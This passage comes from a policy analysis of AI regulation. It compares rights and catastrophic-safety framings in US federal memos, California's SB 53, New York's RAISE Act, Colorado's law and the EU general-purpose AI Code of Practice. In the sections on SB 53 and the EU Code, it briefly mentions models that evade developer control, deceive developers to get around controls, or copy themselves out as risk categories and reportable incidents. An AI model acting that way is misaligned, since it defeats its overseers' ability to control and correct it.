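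OMB also listed uses that agencies had to presume affected rights or safety. The rights list included predicting crime, assessing asylum seekers and screening job applicants. The safety list included controlling dams and nuclear reactors, and designing hazardous biological agents. Medical diagnosis was on both lists, probably because bad medical software can injure some patients and unfairly deny care to others.

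Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI shared nine minimum practices. Rights-impacting AI had six more, while safety-impacting AI had none of its own. An agency that used AI to operate a dam had to assess the AI's impact, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent review, monitor it and train staff. An agency that used AI to decide benefit claims had to do all of this and also check for discrimination, consult affected communities, tell people about decisions against them and give them a way to appeal. Where practicable, it also had to let people choose a human decision-maker instead. The extra duties suit benefit claims because each decision affects an identifiable person who can complain, whereas people who live below a dam cannot individually opt out of having AI operate it.

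The memo is good evidence that the two framings can be complementary, because agencies could use the same impact assessment and the same tests for both. But OMB's idea of safety covered much more than catastrophe. It included harassment and could include a single serious injury, and it had no higher tier for disasters that could kill thousands. OMB also classified agencies' uses of AI rather than the capabilities of models, and it left out national security systems. For powerful general-purpose models, it only encouraged agencies to write testing into their contracts, and it listed discriminatory and unsafe outputs together among the things to test for.

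OMB let an agency's chief AI officer waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could also remove the option to have a human decide instead of the software if the human's decisions would be less fair.

### One category in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memo. In a March letter, the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) and its allies urged OMB to keep the minimum practices for both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

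OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. It uses a single category, "high-impact" AI, to cover significant effects on either rights or safety.

| Practice | 2024: safety-impacting | 2024: rights-impacting | 2025: high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
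| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using AI that does not comply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people who interact with the AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check for differences in accuracy between demographic groups | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Consultation | No | Yes, with affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to a person of a decision against them | No | Yes | No |
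| Human review and appeal | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Choice of a human decision-maker | No | Yes, where practicable | No |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so they may be inclined to notice its influence, but the texts support their reading. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise notes that the chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses were all kept.

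The main losses were on the rights side. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared, and the presumed categories no longer include elections or a long list of school and university uses. Friedler and Selbst note that the 2024 memo required agencies to reduce harmful bias even where it was legal, while the new one focuses on violations of existing law. The administration has also narrowed its view of what is illegal. In a 2025 executive order, Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because it disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to. This matters for AI because a hiring tool that learns to mark down women usually does so without anyone wanting it to.

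These cuts followed from the new administration's opposition to equity policies. Merging the categories did not require them, since OMB could have kept the discrimination checks for any high-impact system that makes decisions about people. The merger even extended the right to a human review to safety uses. The 2025 memo added no protection against catastrophe in return for the cuts, and there is still no tier for it.

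OMB could not drop civil rights entirely. As Friedler and Selbst explain, Congress had written civil rights and civil liberties into the AI in Government Act of 2020, one of the laws that require OMB to issue this guidance. Because this part of OMB's mandate comes from a statute, a president cannot revoke it as he could an executive order.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch off their high-impact systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop's reporters asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems. The Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed high-impact systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Department of Homeland Security, whose officers use an app called Mobile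 Fortify to identify people by their faces, had not published an updated inventory. Some reclassifications may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that classifies its own software has an incentive to exempt it, as does a company using the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter.

### The federal turn to security

Biden's 2023 order had combined the framings on a larger scale. It directed agencies to address discrimination by AI and required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order, so the change of president at first reduced federal rules on both rights and catastrophic risk.

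The Commerce Department originally gave its AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, a mission that covered national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign AI systems for security flaws and hostile influence. The British government had renamed and refocused its own institute four months earlier. In both countries political leaders changed the remit, and no new discovery about bias or biological weapons prompted them to do so.

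The White House went further in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. It asked CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It also told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The plan comes closer than any other American policy document to promoting security testing at the expense of rights. But the White House justified the deletions as protecting free speech from ideological bias, not as a way to free up resources for security testing.

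By autumn 2026 President Trump was discussing catastrophic risk directly, though not consistently. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". He did not define a harm or set a threshold in any of these statements. But choosing an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that the White House sees the most serious AI risks as a security matter.

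### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk much more exactly than the federal statements do. The law targets that risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or privacy, as Goodwin points out in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

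The first test is compute. The final text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

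A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's activities with the model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
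- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet every part of this definition, so a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. This last exclusion follows the same logic as the UK institute's uplift studies.

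Legislators emphasized severity over probability, setting exact figures for casualties and damage but requiring only that a risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk merely because nobody can calculate its probability. The exact figures are slightly misleading, because nothing about AI makes 51 victims a catastrophe but not 50. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It also required outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law lowered the casualty threshold and dropped the audit requirement.

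### What developers have to do

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern planning and disclosure. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, and follow it, explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
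- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under California's SB 53, each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law lets the state penalise a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but gives it no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A vague framework may be easier to comply with than a demanding one. The legislators said they wanted transparency first and that further laws might be needed if smaller companies' models became dangerous. They also told the Department of Technology to recommend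 updates to the definitions every year.

SB 53's reporting rules have a gap for stolen models. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If criminals stole a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. But a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident before anyone is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

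The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any "large" developer's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue and recover legal fees. Victims of a catastrophe get no new right to compensation, though they keep any claims they have under other laws.

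### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold.

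The bill published by the New York State Senate now defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. A developer can therefore use one risk assessment in both states. The states differ mostly in how they supervise developers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened |
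| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty the attorney general can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Condition for operating in the state | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office |

The disclosure statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. New York's new office may matter more in the long run, because it can make rules and must recommend updates to the law. The choice of agencies also fits the catastrophic safety framing. California sends the reports to officials who prepare for earthquakes and wildfires, and New York sends them to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Neither state gave the job to its civil rights agency. In both states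 the attorney general seeks the penalties for breaking the main safety duties. New York's new office can also act, after a hearing, against a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, files false information or does not pay its share. The RAISE Act expressly creates no right for private individuals to sue.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Catastrophic risk is therefore a less common focus among the states, despite the attention these two laws have attracted.

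### Colorado retreats from preventing discrimination

In May 2024, Colorado passed the best-known state law on discrimination by AI. It applied to high-risk systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in education, and would have required the companies that make or use them to guard against algorithmic discrimination. This was close to the EU's approach to high-risk systems.

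The law never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

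Colorado's replacement AI law applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Instead of requiring broad impact assessments, it gives people notice that a company uses such a tool, an explanation if the decision goes against them, a chance to correct their data and a meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

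These are real gains for a rejected job applicant, who under the Council of Europe's Convention might never learn that software ranked her. They are much less useful against a pattern of discrimination. If a tool rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, each woman sees only her own rejection, and the explanation she receives may look sensible. Finding the problem requires comparing thousands of results, and the new law drops the general duty that would have given companies a reason to do so. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many important safety and testing requirements are gone.

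Colorado kept notice and explanation for individuals but dropped broad assessments, while the federal OMB kept assessments and testing but no longer requires agencies to tell people about decisions against them. People need both protections because testing finds patterns that no individual can see, and notice lets individuals challenge mistakes that the tests missed.

### Federal pressure on the states

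On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The administration therefore needs a court ruling or an act of Congress, or it can pressure states through federal funding.

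The order criticises Colorado's 2024 law by name, on the theory that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false answers. California's legislators had prepared for federal action in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. New York has a similar arrangement for incident reports.

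California's law on catastrophic risk is in force and Colorado's original law on discrimination never was, but framing alone may not explain this, because the laws also differed in scope and in what they required. SB 53 applies to a few rich companies and mostly requires them to publish and follow their own plans. Colorado's law would have required employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state to prevent discrimination, which is difficult to measure. A broad and costly law on catastrophic risk might have met the same resistance, since the penalties in New York's RAISE Act fell by 90% before it took effect.

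### Civil rights law and its separate enforcers

American protection against discrimination does not depend on AI laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin, whether a manager or a computer rejects the applicant. Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, so Trump's order can stop federal agencies from pursuing such cases but cannot stop a worker from suing. These domestic laws matter more because the United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's Convention.

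Some states have also updated their civil rights rules for AI. California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations, in force since October 2025, that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Illinois changed its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI from January 2026. In these states, civil rights authorities handle discrimination by AI but have no role in supervising frontier models.

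A company can therefore answer to two sets of officials in the same state. Suppose a large California developer's model, acting without meaningful human oversight, shuts down a power grid in a cyberattack that seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer must report this to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it fails to report or did not follow its own safety framework. If the same developer uses the model to screen its own job applicants, the civil rights regulations apply. The older rights laws are stronger in one respect, in that a woman whom the hiring tool rejected because of her sex can sue in her own name, while a person injured in the blackout would have to find a claim outside SB 53.

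## The dispute over fundamental rights in the EU code for general-purpose AI

American legislators mostly wrote separate laws for rights and catastrophe, but in the EU, supporters of both framings claimed the same legal definition of systemic risk. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines as risks that can harm fundamental rights, among other things. The independent experts who turned this duty into a detailed Code of Practice had to decide whether a company must test a new model for discrimination, just as it must test whether the model can help with cyberattacks. They made testing for discrimination compulsory in the first two drafts and optional in the third, then settled on a compromise in July 2025.

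### What makes a risk systemic

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
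- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A biased model easily meets the last condition if thousands of companies build hiring software on it. Whether it meets the market condition is less clear, because discrimination may seriously harm people without much effect on trade, and a purely economic test could exclude such harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues for a broader test, on the ground that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU market. The wording supports this argument by referring to a market impact "due to" harm to rights, but it does not settle which test applies.

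Most of the dispute is about the word "specific", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* shows could mean at least three things:

- The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination could then qualify.

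That legal analysis finds the broad reading preferable but concludes that the law requires a higher level of risk. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as one. Guidelines from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

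On this reading, a company has to compare two levels of risk:

$$\text{added risk} = R_{\text{most advanced}} - R_{\text{less advanced}}$$

In a hypothetical example, an older model helps criminals carry out two major cyberattacks a year, and a new one helps with ten. Hiring software built on either model unfairly rejects 50,000 women a year. The new model adds eight cyberattacks a year but no unfair rejections, so only the cyber risk counts as systemic, regardless of how many women are rejected in total.

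A company cannot assume that the added discrimination is zero, though. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A provider that accepts the narrow reading therefore still has to measure whether its model is more biased than earlier ones.

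The comparison also changes as the technology improves. A model that was among the most advanced last year may no longer be this year, even though its users, uses and dangers have not changed. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law as a flexible legal category, rather than resolving it.

### How a model enters the category

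Article 51 sets the rules for which models are covered, separately from the definition of the risk. A model is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It judges equivalence using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of business users and end users.

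The second route matters for models such as DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), R1 is below the compute threshold based on DeepSeek's statements, but the Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII. A model could therefore enter the category largely because many people use it.

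Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of systemic risks, including harmful bias and discrimination, damage to privacy, major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors. It also links systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but it cannot override the law's articles, so this list is good but not decisive evidence of what legislators had in mind.

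Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, trace the list almost entirely to the first action in the Hiroshima code. The G7 group of large democracies agreed that voluntary code in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. Organisations that follow it undertake to consider bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law as well as dangers to safety. The idea that developers should examine the model itself for risks to rights was therefore already familiar when work on the EU Code began.

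### The risk list, draft by draft

The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The third draft no longer made it compulsory to assess discrimination as a risk.

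| Text | Risks every provider had to treat as systemic | Other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Providers could identify more, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers had to consider privacy, surveillance and illegal content |
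| Third draft | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional, now including discrimination |
| Final Code | The same four | Providers have to consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

Rights groups were unhappy with the first draft even though discrimination was on the list. CDT (2024) thought the draft focused on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" and neglected rights risks for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, likewise warned in its response, *EU AI Act*, that better-evidenced risks could get too few resources. It also doubted that testing a model without regard to its context was the right way to deal with those risks.

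In December the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the entry on discrimination to large-scale illegal discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, and left out intentional misuse. Its examples included automated decisions about large numbers of people and discriminatory patterns passing from one model to many products.

The drafters also said they chose the compulsory risks by considering whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether major international frameworks such as the Hiroshima code recognised it, and whether a model provider could assess it. The resulting compulsory list included discrimination. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey, similarly gave its participants four categories of systemic risk drawn from the Act, including harmful bias and discrimination.

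Three months later, discrimination was on the optional list, along with risks to free expression and privacy, child sexual abuse material, and non-consensual intimate images. The list also included major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, so the drafters were not simply separating rights from physical danger.

### The drafters' reasons

Critics inferred from the third draft that its drafters read "specific" narrowly, treating bias as an old problem that does not result from the newest capabilities. The drafters gave another reason in a passage that CDT quotes. They acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

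There is a good argument for this. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends partly on the job, the applicants and the instructions in the software. The company that makes the hiring tool knows these things, but the model provider may not. If both have to assess the same risk, each may rely on the other, and the model provider may produce only a vague assessment.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also promised to keep the Code's measures proportionate to the risks. Proportionality usually protects people's rights against the state, but here it protected companies from excessive duties and costs. The draft also promised to respect the EU Charter and to be stricter where a severe harm was uncertain.

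CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each of them:

| Law | How it could protect rights | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | The maker of a hiring tool has to manage risks to rights | Risks that the maker cannot reasonably reduce by changing its own tool, because they come from the model |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits the use of personal data | Whether it applies to a trained model depends on a case-by-case assessment |
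| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms have to assess risks to rights | Models outside platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Regulates dominant companies designated as "gatekeepers" | It contains no duty to assess rights, and some model providers are not gatekeepers |

The gap in the high-risk rules is most serious for discrimination. A small software firm usually cannot retrain a biased model or inspect its training data. CDT notes that the third draft required model providers to record their methods for detecting bias but did not require them to share those methods with such firms. The drafters' argument has also weakened since March 2025, because legislators have postponed the duties for hiring tools until December 2027.

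The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards without separately certifying every car that uses them. The analogy works well for defects that carry over from a model into most products, such as a consistent prejudice against a dialect, but it is less convincing for bias that appears only when a recruiter gives the model badly written instructions.

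It is also possible to examine rights at the level of the model. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a three-stage method for doing so, which covers equality and non-discrimination. The code's drafters had considered in December whether model providers could assess each risk, and had kept discrimination on the list.

### The negotiators' objection

In late March 2025, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led its work on the law. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states' governments. They said they had never intended the assessment of rights risks to be voluntary, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

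Their main legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of whether a model belongs in the systemic risk category, which depends on its capabilities or reach, with the question of which risks its provider must then assess. Once a model is in the category, they argued, the provider must assess risks to all the interests that Article 3(65) names, including fundamental rights. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms above a size threshold to assess a list of risks that includes harm to rights.

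Their position conflicts with the text on one point. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are part of the definition of systemic risk, not just of the test for choosing models, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks as defined. If every harm to rights from a designated model counted, those words would have almost no effect. The comparison with platforms gives them little support, because the Digital Services Act does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced platforms. The negotiators' memory of what they agreed is useful evidence, but a court would start with the words that legislators adopted.

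The negotiators have the better argument about models designated for their reach. Suppose the Commission designates a model of modest ability because 100 million people use it. The danger comes from its number of users, not from any capability that weaker models lack. Under the strictest reading of "specific", its provider might have no systemic risk to assess, and the designation would achieve almost nothing, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

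CDT also cites two other parts of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission can write its own rules if technical standards do not adequately address those rights. CDT argues that it would be odd for legislators to treat rights as essential in standards and incident reports but as optional in the assessment meant to prevent incidents.

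Neither side's reading fits everything in the Act. A more defensible reading is probably that every provider must investigate rights risks, and must treat one as systemic if the model's capabilities or reach make the harm substantially worse. This would account for both the word "specific" and the references to rights and reach, but it would exclude some discrimination that the negotiators wanted to cover.

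Civil society participants worried more about practical consequences. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) warned that providers could refuse to share information about optional risks with the companies that use their models, and argued that the Code would be a poor basis for future standards if it mentioned rights only for informational purposes. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would look only at the risks the provider had identified, so they would not catch a provider that had wrongly left out discrimination.

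### How far this was a conflict between framings

The move from compulsory to optional is the best evidence so far that the two framings can conflict. The drafters kept three catastrophic risks and manipulation on the compulsory list, and removed the one risk that was purely about equality. Different mandates cannot explain this decision, because the Act was the same in March as it had been in December.

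But the duties did not conflict, and moving discrimination to the optional list did not reduce the risk from biological weapons. The second draft would have required companies to assess both cyberattacks and discrimination, and testing a model's hacking skill would not have stopped them from also testing it for bias.

Cost seems to have mattered more. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, and they conclude that the process was giving way to corporate pressure. One unnamed participant's remark is weak evidence of why the drafters acted, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* also describes tension during the negotiations, partly because including rights risks would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. The catastrophic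 safety framing gave the drafters a principled way to shorten the list of risks, by asking what is new about the most capable models, but they may have wanted a shorter list partly to save companies money.

### The compromise in the final Code

The word "optional" is gone from the final text. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, divide the material into four parts of an appendix:

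- Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk, one for each interest listed in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights. The examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression.
- Appendix 1.2.1 sets three essential characteristics, which repeat the three conditions in Article 3(65).
- Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. Among them are discriminatory bias, disregard for fundamental rights, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of those rights.
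- Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified risks, carried over from the third draft, which every provider must assess.

Wide reach, speed, a tendency to set off other harms, and damage that is hard to reverse also count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but none of them is essential. Discrimination in widely used hiring software could have several of these characteristics. But a link to high-impact capabilities is essential, so the drafters kept much of their narrow reading.

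Fundamental rights appear among the specified risks only under harmful manipulation. That heading would cover a model that could target an ethnic minority with persuasive political lies on a large scale, but not one that ranks that minority's job applications lower, because nobody is trying to influence anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

### Discrimination and cyber offence compared

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a frontier model. It expects some customers to use the model to find software flaws and others to use it to rank job applicants.

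Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the company has to assess it. It develops scenarios, such as criminals using the model to attack a hospital, and collects evidence from past incidents and experts. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, trying to bring out its full abilities, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

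For discrimination, the company first has to decide whether the risk is systemic. It lists the risks to fundamental rights that could be systemic, taking into account incidents and what it knows about the model, and then uses their characteristics and sources to decide which ones are. If it decides that bias in hiring is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it does not have to assess that risk further.

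If the company decides that the bias is a systemic risk, it has nearly all the same duties as it does for cyber offence. To test for bias, it might give the model identical CVs under men's and women's names and compare the rankings. The Code's only concession for risks outside the four it specifies is that it lets the company use other acceptance criteria if risk tiers are unsuitable. This is sensible because bias is a tendency and does not rise in steps with a model's abilities.

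| Step | Cyber offence | Discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a systemic risk? | Yes, automatically | The provider decides |
| Scenarios, tests and risk estimates | Always | Only if the provider treats it as systemic |
| Measurable risk tiers | Always | Other criteria allowed if tiers do not suit |
| Outside evaluation | Normally | Normally, but only if the provider treats it as systemic |
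| Report to the AI Office | Full assessment | At least a description of how the provider looked for rights risks |

The provider therefore has a reason to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because deciding otherwise would mean more work and perhaps a delayed release. The AI Act's Article 6(3) filter for high-risk systems has the same weakness. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the result a "fundamental rights gap" and doubts that providers and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* asks more generally whether providers will exploit the ambiguous terms in the definition.

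The gap is smaller than it was in the third draft because a company must now consider rights risks. It has to describe how it looked for them in a report to the AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Officials can challenge reasoning they find weak. The Code also mentions community consultations and research on vulnerable groups as ways to gather evidence. These resemble the stakeholder engagement in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method.

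The drafters' interest in added risk also affects the Code's security rules. A provider does not have to follow the rules for protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for cyberattacks, since a thief would gain little. The same reasoning fits discrimination poorly, since a woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of her sex is harmed just as much when other models are equally biased.

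### When something goes wrong

Providers have to report serious incidents that their models led to, directly or indirectly, or that they have good reason to suspect their models caused. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 |
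| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

The order of the deadlines seems to reflect how quickly a problem could spread and how much officials could still do to contain it, rather than moral gravity, since a death comes after a cybersecurity breach. A failing power grid needs attention within hours, whereas a discriminatory hiring tool may have been in use for months before anyone notices. Even so, fifteen days is a long time if the tool rejects thousands of people a week.

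The first report must identify the harm and the victims or affected group, as far as the provider knows. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. California's SB 53 does not cover breaches of rights law.

Providers must report a breach of rights law even if they never treated discrimination as a systemic risk. This could gradually narrow the gap in the Code. Providers have to consider serious incidents when they list possible systemic risks, so a company that had reported several cases of unlawful bias would find it harder to dismiss the next one. But someone has to trace the discrimination to the model first, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know which company trained it.

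### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can demand information, ask for access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation.

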